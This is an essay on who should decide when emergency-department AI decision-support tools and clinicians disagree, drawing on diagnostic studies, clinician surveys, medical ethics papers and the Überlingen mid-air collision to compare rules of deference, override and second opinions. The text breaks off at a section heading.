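# Who decides when AI and clinicians disagree in an emergency: protocols agreed in advance

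## AI advice in the emergency department and what counts as a disagreement

Emergency departments increasingly use decision support systems, software that gives clinicians alerts, scores, diagnoses or recommendations about a patient but does not treat anyone. Sometimes the software favors one action and the clinician another, and they may have only minutes to choose. A conflict-resolution protocol is a written rule, adopted before such a case arises, that sets who decides and what staff do for the patient in the meantime. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a protocol, so the case for any version has to draw on experiments on clinicians, systems already in use, ethics, law, and older escalation rules in medicine and aviation.

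"AI" is a loose term for the tools emergency departments use. Rose and Preiksaitis (2025), in *What Do We Mean When We Say “AI?”*, point out that some clinicians use it to mean a language-model assistant, while others mean a regression-based calculator, an image classifier or a dashboard. They would rather people asked what a given tool is for, what data it uses, how much depends on it and who supervises it. Those questions are easiest to answer by following a patient.

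### One patient, from the door to a bed

In an invented case, a neighbor finds a 68-year-old woman on the kitchen floor. She arrives by ambulance, confused, with a pulse of 118 and a temperature of 37.9°C. The cause could be an infection, a stroke, a bleed in the head, a seizure or a heart rhythm problem. *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine* (Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf, 2026) describes software relevant to most of these.

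The triage nurse sees the patient first and assigns an acuity level, which determines how soon a doctor sees the patient. Triage software can combine the patient's age, complaint, vital signs and past records into an estimate of the risk of needing intensive care. The triage nurse and the charge nurse, who runs the floor and assigns rooms, both act on that estimate. Ashiq and colleagues note that a triage alert may have to appear before the patient goes to a room to be useful.

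The patient next has an electrocardiogram (ECG), which comes with a computer interpretation beside the tracing. A resident, a qualified doctor still training in a specialty, reads both. The attending physician supervises the resident and is responsible for the patient's care. When the blood results arrive, an alert may fire for sepsis, which is organ damage from the body's response to an infection. The alert prompts the nurse or resident to start cultures, antibiotics and fluids. These alerts have a mixed record. Ashiq and colleagues cite an outside evaluation that found the Epic Sepsis Model performed much worse than expected, and a prospective study at several sites that reported better outcomes after the sites introduced a different system.

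She then has a CT scan of her head. Software checks it for signs of bleeding and, if it finds any, moves the scan up the radiologist's list. The radiologist is a consultant, which in American hospitals means a specialist from outside the emergency team who advises on request (in British hospitals it means the senior doctor in charge). The resident, still unsure, may type a summary of the case into a large language model and ask for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of what could be wrong. By the time the attending decides whether to admit her or send her home, bed managers may already have seen a model's prediction that she will probably need a bed.

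The person who acts on the AI's output changes several times in one visit. The form of the output also changes, which affects whether anyone gets a chance to object. A sepsis alert interrupts someone, who can reject it. The CT software reorders the queue of scans, and a radiologist who would have read a particular scan sooner may never learn that the software placed it below others.

### Why the question is live

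Recent evidence suggests that language models are neither reliably worse than emergency staff, who could then ignore them, nor reliably better, in which case staff could follow them. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses, using what the record held at each of three points in the visit. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from the model. The table gives the share of patients for whom a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

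| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Evaluation by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the count was 51 patients for the model, compared with 42 and 38 for the physicians. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two points but not at admission.

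The study's methods affect how widely its results apply. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure more fully, though its percentages differ slightly because it covered 79 patients. The hospital later admitted every patient, so the sample includes nobody whom a doctor rightly sent home. The two comparison physicians were internists, not emergency physicians. At triage the model worked from the nurse's note, the vital signs, the acuity level and the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, so a person had already examined the patient and chosen what to record. At the later points the record also contained the treating doctors' reasoning.

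The model and the two physicians worked only from text and did not see the patient or the images. OpenAI released the model, o1, in December 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues say that newer models have replaced the version they used in most of their experiments. They expect newer models to do as well or better, which is plausible but needs its own test. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, since emergency decisions are mostly about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next. In a separate experiment on teaching cases, the model did not list significantly more of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones emergency clinicians most fear missing, than physicians did. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, added that nobody had analyzed where or for whom the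 model fails.

The most useful number for a protocol would be how often the physician was right when the model was wrong, but it can't be calculated from the published percentages. At triage the model missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients. Physician 1's 42 correct lists could include all 25 of those patients or none of them. Depending on the overlap, exactly one of the two had the diagnosis in as few as 9 patients or as many as 59 (calculated from the published totals). Although the model had the better average, this physician might have to correct it rarely or in as many as a third of cases.

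Surveys of how many clinicians get this kind of advice measure different things, and several got answers from only a small share of the people they targeted. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors in the UK, emailed 18,808 members and fellows in June 2025. Of the 571 who answered the question on clinical use, 16% used AI tools every day, 15% weekly, 6% monthly, 33% rarely and 30% never. When the college published the results in *‘The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI’* (2026), it highlighted that 69% used personal access to tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions. Only 305 people answered that question. If everyone who skipped it was a non-user, the share would be nearer 37%.

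*Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence* (Shy, Baloescu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with 658 replies, equal to 2% of the membership of the American College of Emergency Physicians. Of the respondents, 22% used AI decision support provided by their institution, 14% used AI to help read X-rays or CT scans, and 31% used tools from outside their institution, such as ChatGPT. *Real-World Usage and Perceptions of LLMs Among Emergency Physicians* (Okada, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 362 emergency physicians in Japan in the summer of 2025. Four in five had used a language model, and 43.1% named clinical decision support as a purpose.

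The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 17% of US physicians across all specialties used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% covers "awareness or use" and includes physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offers, while 72% had worked at least one application into their practice. None of these surveys counted disagreements, but together they make it likely that many emergency physicians now see AI output about their own patients, some of it from tools the hospital did not choose.

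### What counts as a disagreement

For the purposes of a protocol, an AI and a clinician disagree when the AI's output points to a different action from the one the clinician prefers. Different diagnoses alone are not enough. If a language model ranks stroke first for a woman found on the kitchen floor and the attending ranks a bleed first, both diagnoses require an immediate CT scan, so there is nothing to resolve until the scan comes back.

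Conversely, a clinician can share the software's estimate of a patient's risk and still disagree with its alert. Let B be the benefit of antibiotics to a patient who has sepsis and H the harm to one who does not. Antibiotics are worth giving when the probability of sepsis is above H/(H + B). Suppose the hospital has set its alert to fire at 10%, which implies that B is nine times H. The attending thinks B is only four times H, which gives a threshold of 20%. The software estimates a patient's risk at 15% and the attending would have guessed the same, yet the alert fires and the attending wants to wait. The attending's disagreement is with whoever set the threshold, and more information about the patient's current risk will not settle it.

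A low triage score suggests that the patient can wait, so a nurse who wants the patient seen now disagrees with it. A sepsis alert that has not fired is harder to classify, because it could mean that the risk is low or that nobody has entered the blood results yet. A department has to decide in advance whether a missing alert counts as output.

### Mistakes, malfunctions and faultless disagreements

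Disagreements also differ in their cause. In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, the RWTH Aachen University ethicists Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) sort them by where the error lies. They call the broad category "conflict" and keep "disagreement" for cases where neither side has made an error, though "faultless disagreement" is a clearer name for those. Their examples come from breast cancer diagnosis, but the same division applies to the woman in the emergency department.

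A mistake is the clinician's error. For example, the sepsis alert fires partly because the patient's lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues are short of oxygen, is high. The resident has opened the result from her visit last month, which was normal, and sees no reason for the alert. A malfunction is the system's error, as when the patient moves during the CT scan and the software marks the resulting streak as a bleed. In a faultless disagreement, both positions are reasonable on the evidence. The alert fires on the patient's pulse, temperature and lactate, but the attending has heard from the neighbor that she was shaking on the floor. The attending knows that a seizure can cause all three signs and wants to repeat the lactate before giving antibiotics, although infection remains quite possible.

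Kempt and colleagues also count cases where both sides are wrong as faultless disagreements, which is hard to square with the idea that nobody is at fault. But their main point holds, that the right remedy depends on the cause. If one side has made a mistake or malfunctioned, the remedy is to side with the other. In a faultless disagreement, neither side can be ruled out that way, so somebody has to make a judgment.

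At the bedside, staff can see that the AI's output and a colleague's plan do not match, but not whether the cause lies in a data entry, the software or the disease itself. For example, if a nurse swaps two ECG electrodes, software that is working correctly will print a false reading. By Kempt and colleagues' definition, this is a mistake in operating the system, but it looks like a malfunction to the resident holding the printout.

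When a human colleague disagrees, a physician usually asks for reasons. Kempt and colleagues argue that this is impossible with deep neural networks, because their workings give the physician no reasons to dispute. They count a disagreement as meaningful only if the physician can understand how the suggestion came about. Language models have changed this somewhat since 2022 because they give reasons on request, but those reasons are of limited help because they can be plausible and still incorrect. Ashiq and colleagues list this among several risks of using language models in emergency care.

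The correct diagnosis also tends to become clear only later. To establish the final diagnoses in the Boston study, two physicians read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, which is much more information than a resident has during a night shift. Even when they knew those diagnoses, the two graders gave the same quality score to only 54% of the lists before they discussed their differences.

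Some errors do yield to a quick check. The resident can look at the date on the lactate, the radiologist can look at the streak, and the nurse can repeat the ECG with the electrodes in the right places. These checks take a minute or two and are worth doing before anything else. What they leave behind is a mixture that staff cannot sort in time, so a protocol whose first step is to identify the kind of disagreement would stall on the hard cases. It has to work from what staff can observe, such as the two competing actions, the danger of each and the time available. (Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement", that a physician must consult a second one when a diagnostic AI contradicts the first, has this property, since it applies whatever the cause.)

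### When a colleague takes the AI's side

Often the dispute is between two people, as when a resident wants to start antibiotics because an alert fired and the attending does not. Departments already know how to handle this. The attending outranks the resident, and the resident can explain her reasoning, answer questions and report what she saw at the bedside. It would be a mistake to run every such argument through a special procedure for AI, even though none of this is true of the alert on its own.

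Whether the resident and the alert count as two opinions also depends on how she reached hers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five patients like this one has sepsis, and the alert is three times as likely to fire in a patient with sepsis as in one without. The alert then raises the probability of sepsis from 20% to 43%. If the resident suspected sepsis before she saw the alert, and her judgment is equally informative and goes wrong for unrelated reasons, the two together raise it to 69%. If she read the alert and went along with it, the probability stays at 43%, even though the attending now has her opinion as well as the alert. The attending can learn a good deal by asking what she thought before she saw the alert.

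The attending can ask that question only if they know that someone consulted an AI. A hospital's own alerts are recorded, but a chatbot's answer on a personal phone usually is not. In the Japanese survey, Okada and colleagues found that the odds of using a language model for clinical decisions fell by about 3% with each year of a physician's age, so the junior doctor in an argument may well be more likely to have consulted one. Kempt and colleagues also worry about physicians who get the machine's diagnosis first and adopt it without having formed their own. In those cases no disagreement surfaces, so a protocol that requires one will not be triggered.

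## Giving the last word to the AI or to the clinician

A department could settle every disagreement in advance with a single instruction, either "follow the AI" or "follow the clinician". Both work at night when there is nobody to call, and neither delays the patient's care. "Follow the AI" is a rule of deference, which means adopting a recommendation because it is the AI's. "Follow the clinician" gives the clinician an unlimited right to override the AI, which means setting its output aside.

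### The argument for following the AI

The philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* (2021), give a clear version of the argument for deference:

1. In some areas of medicine, AI systems will be more accurate, more reliable and better informed than human practitioners.
2. A practitioner who knows of such a source should treat it as an expert and bring her own verdict into line with it.
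3. So she has an obligation, other things being equal, to follow the AI.

Bjerring and Busch start from the case of a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan and ought to adopt the opinion a specialist would form. If an AI beats the specialist on everything that makes the specialist worth following, the practitioner ought to follow the AI instead. Bjerring and Busch assume that future systems will meet this condition and don't claim that today's do. They also allow that other considerations could outweigh the obligation, such as practical know-how that nobody can encode, or a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. Rather than recommending deference, their paper argues that deferring to an opaque system would conflict with patient-centered medicine, because doctor and patient could not discuss the reasons for the decision.

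Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, make a milder claim. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently, with about the same confidence. They write that "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice" (quoted in Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*), since the developers probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several experts.

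The algorithm stands in for a panel of experts, but those experts labeled other patients' images and never saw this lesion. If they shared a bad habit, the algorithm probably learned it. Grote and Berens argue that machine learning may improve diagnosis while making it harder to assess how reliable any given diagnosis is.

### What a higher average leaves open

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI is right for 90% of patients and a clinician for 85% on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs antibiotics now. Whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. Among 1,000 patients, the AI gives 50 more correct answers than the clinician. All 50 must come from disagreements, because when the two agree they are both right or both wrong. The AI is therefore right more often across the disagreements as a whole. This is a reason to defer to the AI, and a department that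 always gives the clinician the last word needs a reason for accepting 50 more errors per 1,000 patients.

The same may not be true of every kind of disagreement. Suppose that for 200 of the patients the clinician knows something important that isn't in the record, like the neighbor's report that the woman on the kitchen floor was shaking.

| | Clinician knows something important that is missing from the record | All other patients | Total |
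| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Both right | 140 | 660 | 800 |
| Only the AI right | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Only the clinician right | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| AI right overall | 150 (75%) | 750 (94%) | 900 (90%) |
| Clinician right overall | 180 (90%) | 670 (84%) | 850 (85%) |

In the first group, the clinician is right in 40 of the 50 disagreements. In the second, the AI is right in 90 of the 100. Always following the AI produces 900 correct decisions, and always following the clinician produces 850. Following the clinician in the first group and the AI in the second produces 930.

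The extra 30 depend on clinicians claiming the exception only where it applies, but a clinician can nearly always think of something the software didn't know. If they also claimed it in 38 of the other 100 disagreements, chosen no better than at random, plain deference would do slightly better. So the exception has to be something a colleague could check, such as a witness's account, a finding on examination, or a drug the ambulance crew gave but nobody charted. An experienced doctor's bad feeling about a patient may also be a good guide, but the department would have to count how often it was right before accepting it as grounds for the exception.

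Some evidence suggests that missing information matters this much. Bjerring and Busch cite a study of retinal scans in which a deep learning system made errors in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. They add in a footnote that the differences between such systems and clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians also had the patient's history and notes. They set this aside by assuming that future systems will have more information than even expert practitioners. In an emergency department, a system will have that information only if somebody types it in. The record is nearly empty during the first minutes of a visit, and the clinician at the bedside may know a good deal that isn't in it.

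The same footnote credits a reviewer with suggesting that junior clinicians, who might have less information than experienced ones, could have a stronger obligation to follow the AI. But on a night shift, the resident may have more information than the attending, because the resident has examined the patient and spoken to the neighbor, while the attending has heard a summary over the phone.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a compromise, the "peer model", in which the clinician and the algorithm each assign probabilities to the possible diagnoses and the department averages the two sets. Averaging has the same weakness. Suppose the AI puts sepsis at 50%, while the clinician, who knows about the shaking, puts it at 10%. The average of 30% would trigger antibiotics at a 20% threshold, even though the clinician's lower figure is based on a fact the AI never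 received.

### Unfamiliar patients and unequal mistakes

An AI can also have all the information and still fail because the patient differs from the people in its training data. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* contrasts the errors of clinicians, which are mostly particular to the individual, with those of an algorithm, which affect whole subgroups of patients in every hospital that uses the same model. Its further claim that performance across a test population supports no inference about an individual patient is too strong. A nurse who knows that one in ten patients with a certain score has sepsis knows something useful about the next patient with that score. The inference is unreliable when the patient differs from the test population in a way that matters. Pregnancy, for example, raises the resting pulse, so a sepsis model trained on data from few pregnant women might raise an alarm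 too readily for them.

A department can look for systematic errors and allow for them in its protocol, but it can't list in advance the patients a tired doctor will misjudge. If its audit shows that the model does badly in pregnancy, for example, the department can exempt pregnant patients from any rule that clinicians defer to the model.

Accuracy alone also can't settle the matter because, as with the threshold for antibiotics, some mistakes do more harm than others. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the stomach. The physician suspects the stomach and recommends outpatient follow-up. The AI gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends admission. Suppose the physician is right in 80% of disagreements like this one. The AI's plan is still better if sending home a patient with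 a heart problem is more than four times as bad as admitting one with a stomach problem, which it probably is.

Patients can also want different things from treatment. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* points out that most algorithms recommend whichever treatment maximizes life expectancy, while some patients would rather have less pain. If a frail man has said he doesn't want a breathing tube, an accurate prediction that intubation would prolong his life is no reason to intubate him.

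### The argument for letting the clinician decide

The argument for letting clinicians override the AI rests on two claims. The first is that only a human can answer for a decision, which includes explaining it to the patient's family and facing the consequences if it was wrong. The second is that only a human sees the whole patient, including things no one has recorded.

Professional and international bodies mostly support some version of giving clinicians the last word. The American Medical Association's 2024 policy calls for "specified qualified human intervention points" in clinical decisions that AI influences, and for a person who can override the AI's output, with few exceptions. In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the World Health Organization seeks to ensure that "a clinician can override decisions made by AI systems". The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems.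 The Montreal Declaration of 2018 would reserve the final decision for a human being "where time and circumstance permit", a qualification that could exclude much of emergency medicine.

Pozzi and colleagues, who bring these statements together, object that a right to override gives clinicians no guidance on when to use it. The American Medical Association's policy allows a resident either to dismiss a sepsis alert or to start antibiotics because of it, so the policy doesn't help her choose. It does make clear that a human is the decision holder, the person whose choice stands, which is useful if a department has been vague about this.

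Someone has to be accountable for the decision, but it doesn't follow that this person's first opinion should win. An attending can answer for having followed an alert, just as she answers for acting on a radiologist's report that she couldn't have written. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* describes the clinician as a fiduciary, someone bound to act in another's interests, who must make sure that decisions serve the patient rather than simply follow the model's forecasts. That duty will sometimes require her to follow the model's recommendation over her own judgment, when the recommendation is better.

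An emergency physician may not see the whole patient. She may have spent four minutes with this patient and have eleven more waiting, while software can process years of old results that she has had no time to open. In the table above, she is the better judge for 200 patients. Among the other 800, she is right in only 10 of 100 disagreements, yet a blanket right of override gives her the last word in all of them.

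It is hard to say how often clinicians harm real patients by overriding a correct AI. Pozzi and colleagues say such cases are largely under-researched, and their own example of a harmful override is the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, which seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerized safety system.

### What medical students thought

In one survey, most new medical students favored the clinician. McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, asked 844 new students at Munich's two universities what should happen when a physician and a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm differ about a treatment. Of 833 responses on each option, 687 agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail and 70 agreed that the algorithm's should. The students rated each option separately and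 could agree with more than one, and 251 of 823 agreed that the patient should choose.

The question described the algorithm as accurate, and 733 of 825 students considered fewer medical errors an important advantage of AI. Some may not have believed the algorithm was accurate, but others apparently thought that accuracy wasn't enough to decide the matter, and so directly rejected the argument for deferring to the AI.

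However, the survey, published in 2022, was conducted in October 2019, before chatbots were in common use. The respondents were students with a median age of 19 in the first days of their course, and nearly two-thirds said they did not feel well informed about AI in medicine. Their opinions are poor evidence of what experienced emergency staff think now, and they can't show which rule is better for patients.

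*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients can't reasonably be asked to choose between rival authorities when they aren't equipped to assess either. Patients who are well enough can say which risks they would rather run, but the woman from the kitchen floor is too confused to do that.

### The collision over Überlingen

Aviation has faced this choice when people had seconds to act, and it ended up giving the machine priority. A collision over southern Germany on July 1, 2002, made the need for a rule obvious. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) is the official account by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

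A Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a cargo Boeing 757 with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were converging at the same altitude, about 36,000 feet, in airspace controlled from Zurich. One controller there was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and he was busy with a delayed Airbus. Technicians had switched the radar system to a reduced mode for maintenance, which disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen.

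Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of ground controllers. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when each will be closest. At high altitude, it alerts the crew to traffic about 48 seconds before that point. About 35 seconds before it, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate these commands so one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

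The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, when its crew had already started to descend, TCAS issued a "climb" command in the Tupolev and a "descend" command in the Boeing. A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that TCAS had commanded a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the crew acknowledged it and kept descending. The Boeing's crew also descended, following TCAS. They reported this by radio, but the controller was dealing with the Airbus and didn't register it. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

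The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either source of instructions would have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. The BFU found that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened.

The written rules allowed this to happen. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets international standards, told pilots in one document to avoid maneuvers opposite to a TCAS command. In another, it protected their freedom to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict, much like the right of override that medical bodies now endorse. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, but it also prohibited maneuvers against TCAS. There had been a warning 17 months earlier, when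 two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people aboard nearly collided in almost identical circumstances (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*).

Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS whatever the controller said, unless doing so was too dangerous. ICAO clarified its rules to give the TCAS warning priority. In 2004 BFU asked for still clearer wording that would let pilots disregard a command if following it would endanger the aircraft, but never let them fly in the opposite direction to the command.

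### Why the aviation rule works, and what medicine lacks

The strongest reason for this rule does not apply at the bedside. TCAS gives two aircraft coordinated commands, so a pilot who does the opposite of one may steer into the other aircraft as its crew obeys theirs. An attending who ignores a sepsis alert may be making a mistake, but no second doctor is making a matching move on the assumption that she complied.

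TCAS also has better information than the people it overrules. It recalculates the time to closest approach every second. The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so he couldn't yet see that the Boeing was descending, and he had no display of the TCAS commands. BFU accepted the principle that pilots should have the final decision but said a pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS. An emergency physician often has a better basis than the software because only she can examine the patient.

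The harm from obeying a false alarm also differs. A pilot usually changes altitude briefly and then returns to the assigned level. A clot-dissolving drug can cause a fatal bleed, and nobody can take it back once it is given. Some emergency department decisions are closer to the pilot's, such as repeating an ECG or having a doctor see a patient sooner than planned. Deferring to the AI is easier to defend in those cases, although moving one patient up the queue moves others down.

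The timing also differs. BFU calls TCAS the "last line of defence" because it issues a command only when the ordinary means of keeping aircraft apart have failed or are failing, whereas a sepsis alert may fire before a doctor has seen the patient. Pilots also learn within a minute whether the maneuver worked, because the system announces that they are clear of the conflict, but a doctor who gives antibiotics because of an alert may never learn whether the patient needed them.

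A department can copy the uniformity of the TCAS rule. The designers of TCAS expected every crew to begin the maneuver within five seconds, without asking a controller first, and that takes a rule that everyone has practiced. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, investigators concluded that both crews were following the procedures they had learned. The equivalent in a hospital would be a nurse trained to start antibiotics when the alert fires, working with an attending trained to wait until she has assessed the patient herself. Both would be doing their jobs correctly, but the patient's treatment would depend on which of them reached the bed first.

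## Asking a second physician

A department that wants neither the AI's nor the clinician's diagnosis to prevail automatically can bring in another doctor. The "rule of disagreement" in Kempt and Nagel's *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021) requires this whenever an autonomous AI system's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge. If the two diagnoses match, the physician can go ahead without a second opinion.

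Many doctors would apparently choose this themselves. *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice* reports a survey that asked what to do when a physician disagrees with an equally accurate AI. Of 162 physicians who answered, 86 would request a third opinion (the AI's being the second), 72 would go with the physician and one would go with the AI. When the question described the AI as more accurate than physicians, 108 of 160 wanted a third opinion and only 18 would follow the AI. (These totals come from adding up the published subgroups.)

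### Why it has to be a physician

Kempt and Nagel begin with how second opinions work now. A patient may ask for one, a doctor may consult a colleague, or an institution may require one for certain cases. In German breast cancer screening, for example, a second expert automatically checks the first physician's diagnosis. The second doctor should take as much care as if nobody else had looked at the case.

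Kempt and Nagel treat two licensed physicians as epistemic peers, people equally well placed to judge a question. When peers look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions, each has a reason to become less confident. The physician in charge is responsible for the final diagnosis, so she has to justify dismissing her colleague's opinion, which Kempt and Nagel call the burden of proof.

She can meet that burden with a colleague by talking. The resident points to the high lactate, the attending replies that a seizure would also raise it, and one persuades the other or they agree to repeat the test. Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI system can't take part in this exchange because its output depends on the data, not on anyone's arguments. They consider tools such as LIME, which summarizes the features that most influenced an output. But the physician has to interpret the summary using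 her own assumptions, so she may read her own reasoning into it. She also can't adjust the system's settings until the answer looks sensible, because the system would then no longer be a check on her.

A clinician who disagrees with an AI tool is left with a contrary opinion that she can neither confirm nor properly rebut. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives an example of the work this creates. An endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. To override the tool, the endocrinologist has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. Under the rule of disagreement, a second physician would share that burden, and can ask questions, offer reasons and be held accountable for their advice.

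Kempt and Nagel argue that accuracy alone does not give an AI the same standing as a colleague, because following the more accurate side leaves a disagreement "merely decided in favour of one side", without resolving it. They imagine a physician who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. They say the first physician may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

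A colleague's opinion is easier to assess when the colleague can answer questions, but it is still good evidence when they can't. An attending would act on a radiologist's report of a bleed on a CT scan even if the radiologist then became unreachable. Being able to question a colleague therefore matters less than has been suggested.

### Opinion or test result

The rule requires nothing further when the AI and the physician agree. Kempt and Nagel argue that the physician has no new reason to suspect a mistake and no opposing view to answer. The AI's output can count as confirming evidence, like that of any reliable tool, and nobody has to ask how the system reached it. Most of the savings come from these cases, because the AI replaces a second human reader.

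Protocols that require a second physician when the AI disagrees treat its output as evidence if it matches the first physician's diagnosis and as an opinion that someone must answer if it doesn't. If a blood test contradicted an attending's diagnosis, she would probably repeat the test or look for an explanation before calling a colleague.

Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, treats AI more like the blood test. She argues that a decision support system is neither superior nor inferior to a clinician overall, nor a peer. It can draw on far more data, but it doesn't understand how the facts about a patient fit together. In her example, a system mistakes a trans woman's high estrogen for a symptom of disease and recommends lowering it, although the patient takes estrogen by choice. Hirmiz calls such a system an "epistemic nudge", which clinicians should consider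 but need not follow. She compares it to a urine drug test, which doctors use knowing it can give false positives and false negatives.

In interviews reported in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some clinicians compared consulting an AI about a possible melanoma to asking a more expert colleague, while others compared it to asking a peer or a less expert colleague.

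### What the rule leaves unclear

Kempt and Nagel limit the rule to systems that can produce a complete diagnosis, and exclude tools that add information or answer one part of the question. A sepsis alert or a bleed detector arguably falls outside the rule, though an attending could disagree with either one. The rule applies when the AI "contradicts" the physician, but the paper's introduction says the AI has to deviate "too far". A better trigger for a department would be whether the two diagnoses call for different actions.

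It is also unclear whose choice stands after the second physician gives an opinion. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a shorter account for general readers, Kempt and Nagel say that the extra human opinion would "break the tie", which sounds like a majority vote. But their paper leaves the final diagnosis to the physician in charge. Luxton (2022) also reads the rule as keeping that physician in charge in *AI decision-support*, one of the commentaries on the rule in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. If the second physician sides with the AI and the first is still unconvinced, the two readings give opposite results.

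The rule also assumes that a second physician is available. Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places with no doctors, where the need for care outweighs the worry about responsibility. They don't discuss a department with only one doctor on duty overnight. Such a department would have to arrange for a reviewer it can reach before it could follow the rule.

### Whether agreement needs justifying too

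In *Agree to disagree*, another commentary in the journal, Jongsma and Sand (2022) accept that physicians can exchange reasons with each other but not with an opaque AI. They object to the claim that only disagreement calls for justification. A physician who asks for a second opinion should be able to say why she was unsure, why she chose that colleague and what she learned, whether or not the colleague agrees with her.

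Jongsma and Sand also argue that reaching the same conclusion may not amount to real agreement. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, by different rules of thumb or by coincidence, and they find this out only by talking. A physician who doesn't want her views "naively" confirmed must therefore explain why she counts the AI's output as confirmation, which she can't do without knowing what produced it. They think this matters less for simple tasks, such as judging skin cancer by its appearance, where the features the AI uses are closely linked to the disease.

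They conclude that if disagreement requires another physician, agreement must as well. Every case would then need a second physician, and the AI would slow diagnosis instead of speeding it up. They consider this a significant reason to reject the rule. They suggest instead making AI systems easier to interpret and training physicians to watch for problems such as declining accuracy or poor data.

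Kempt and Nagel don't seem to have published a direct reply. Hirmiz defends the usefulness of agreement with an example about wedding cake. She and her partner both like the red velvet cake best, she for its sweetness and he for its texture. If they learned that their reasons differ, they would have no cause to order a different cake. But a cake they both like is the right one for them, whereas two diagnosticians can agree and both be wrong. She argues more convincingly that disagreement generally demands more justification than agreement, even if agreement demands some.

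The invented figures from the previous section illustrate her point. The AI and the clinician agreed on 850 of the 1,000 patients and were both wrong about 50 of them, or 6%. They disagreed on 150, and the clinician was wrong about 100 of those, or 67%. A second physician with limited time should therefore review the disagreements.

Reviewing every agreement could even do harm. Suppose the second physician is right 80% of the time, whatever the others concluded. In the 850 cases where the AI and the first physician agreed, she would object to 40 of the 50 wrong decisions and 160 of the 800 right ones. Four out of five of her objections would be mistaken, so a department that always acted on them would make its results much worse. To avoid this, the two physicians would have to discuss each objection, which takes time.

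Whether the rule saves work depends on what a department does now. German screening already uses a second expert, so replacing that expert with an AI whenever the AI agrees with the first expert would reduce the work. Many emergency decisions get no formal second opinion today, so with these figures the rule would add 150 reviews per 1,000 patients, or 1,000 if it also covered agreements. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* points out that a second physician's review uses a lot of resources and may bring in that physician's own subjective judgment.

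### A small clot in the lung

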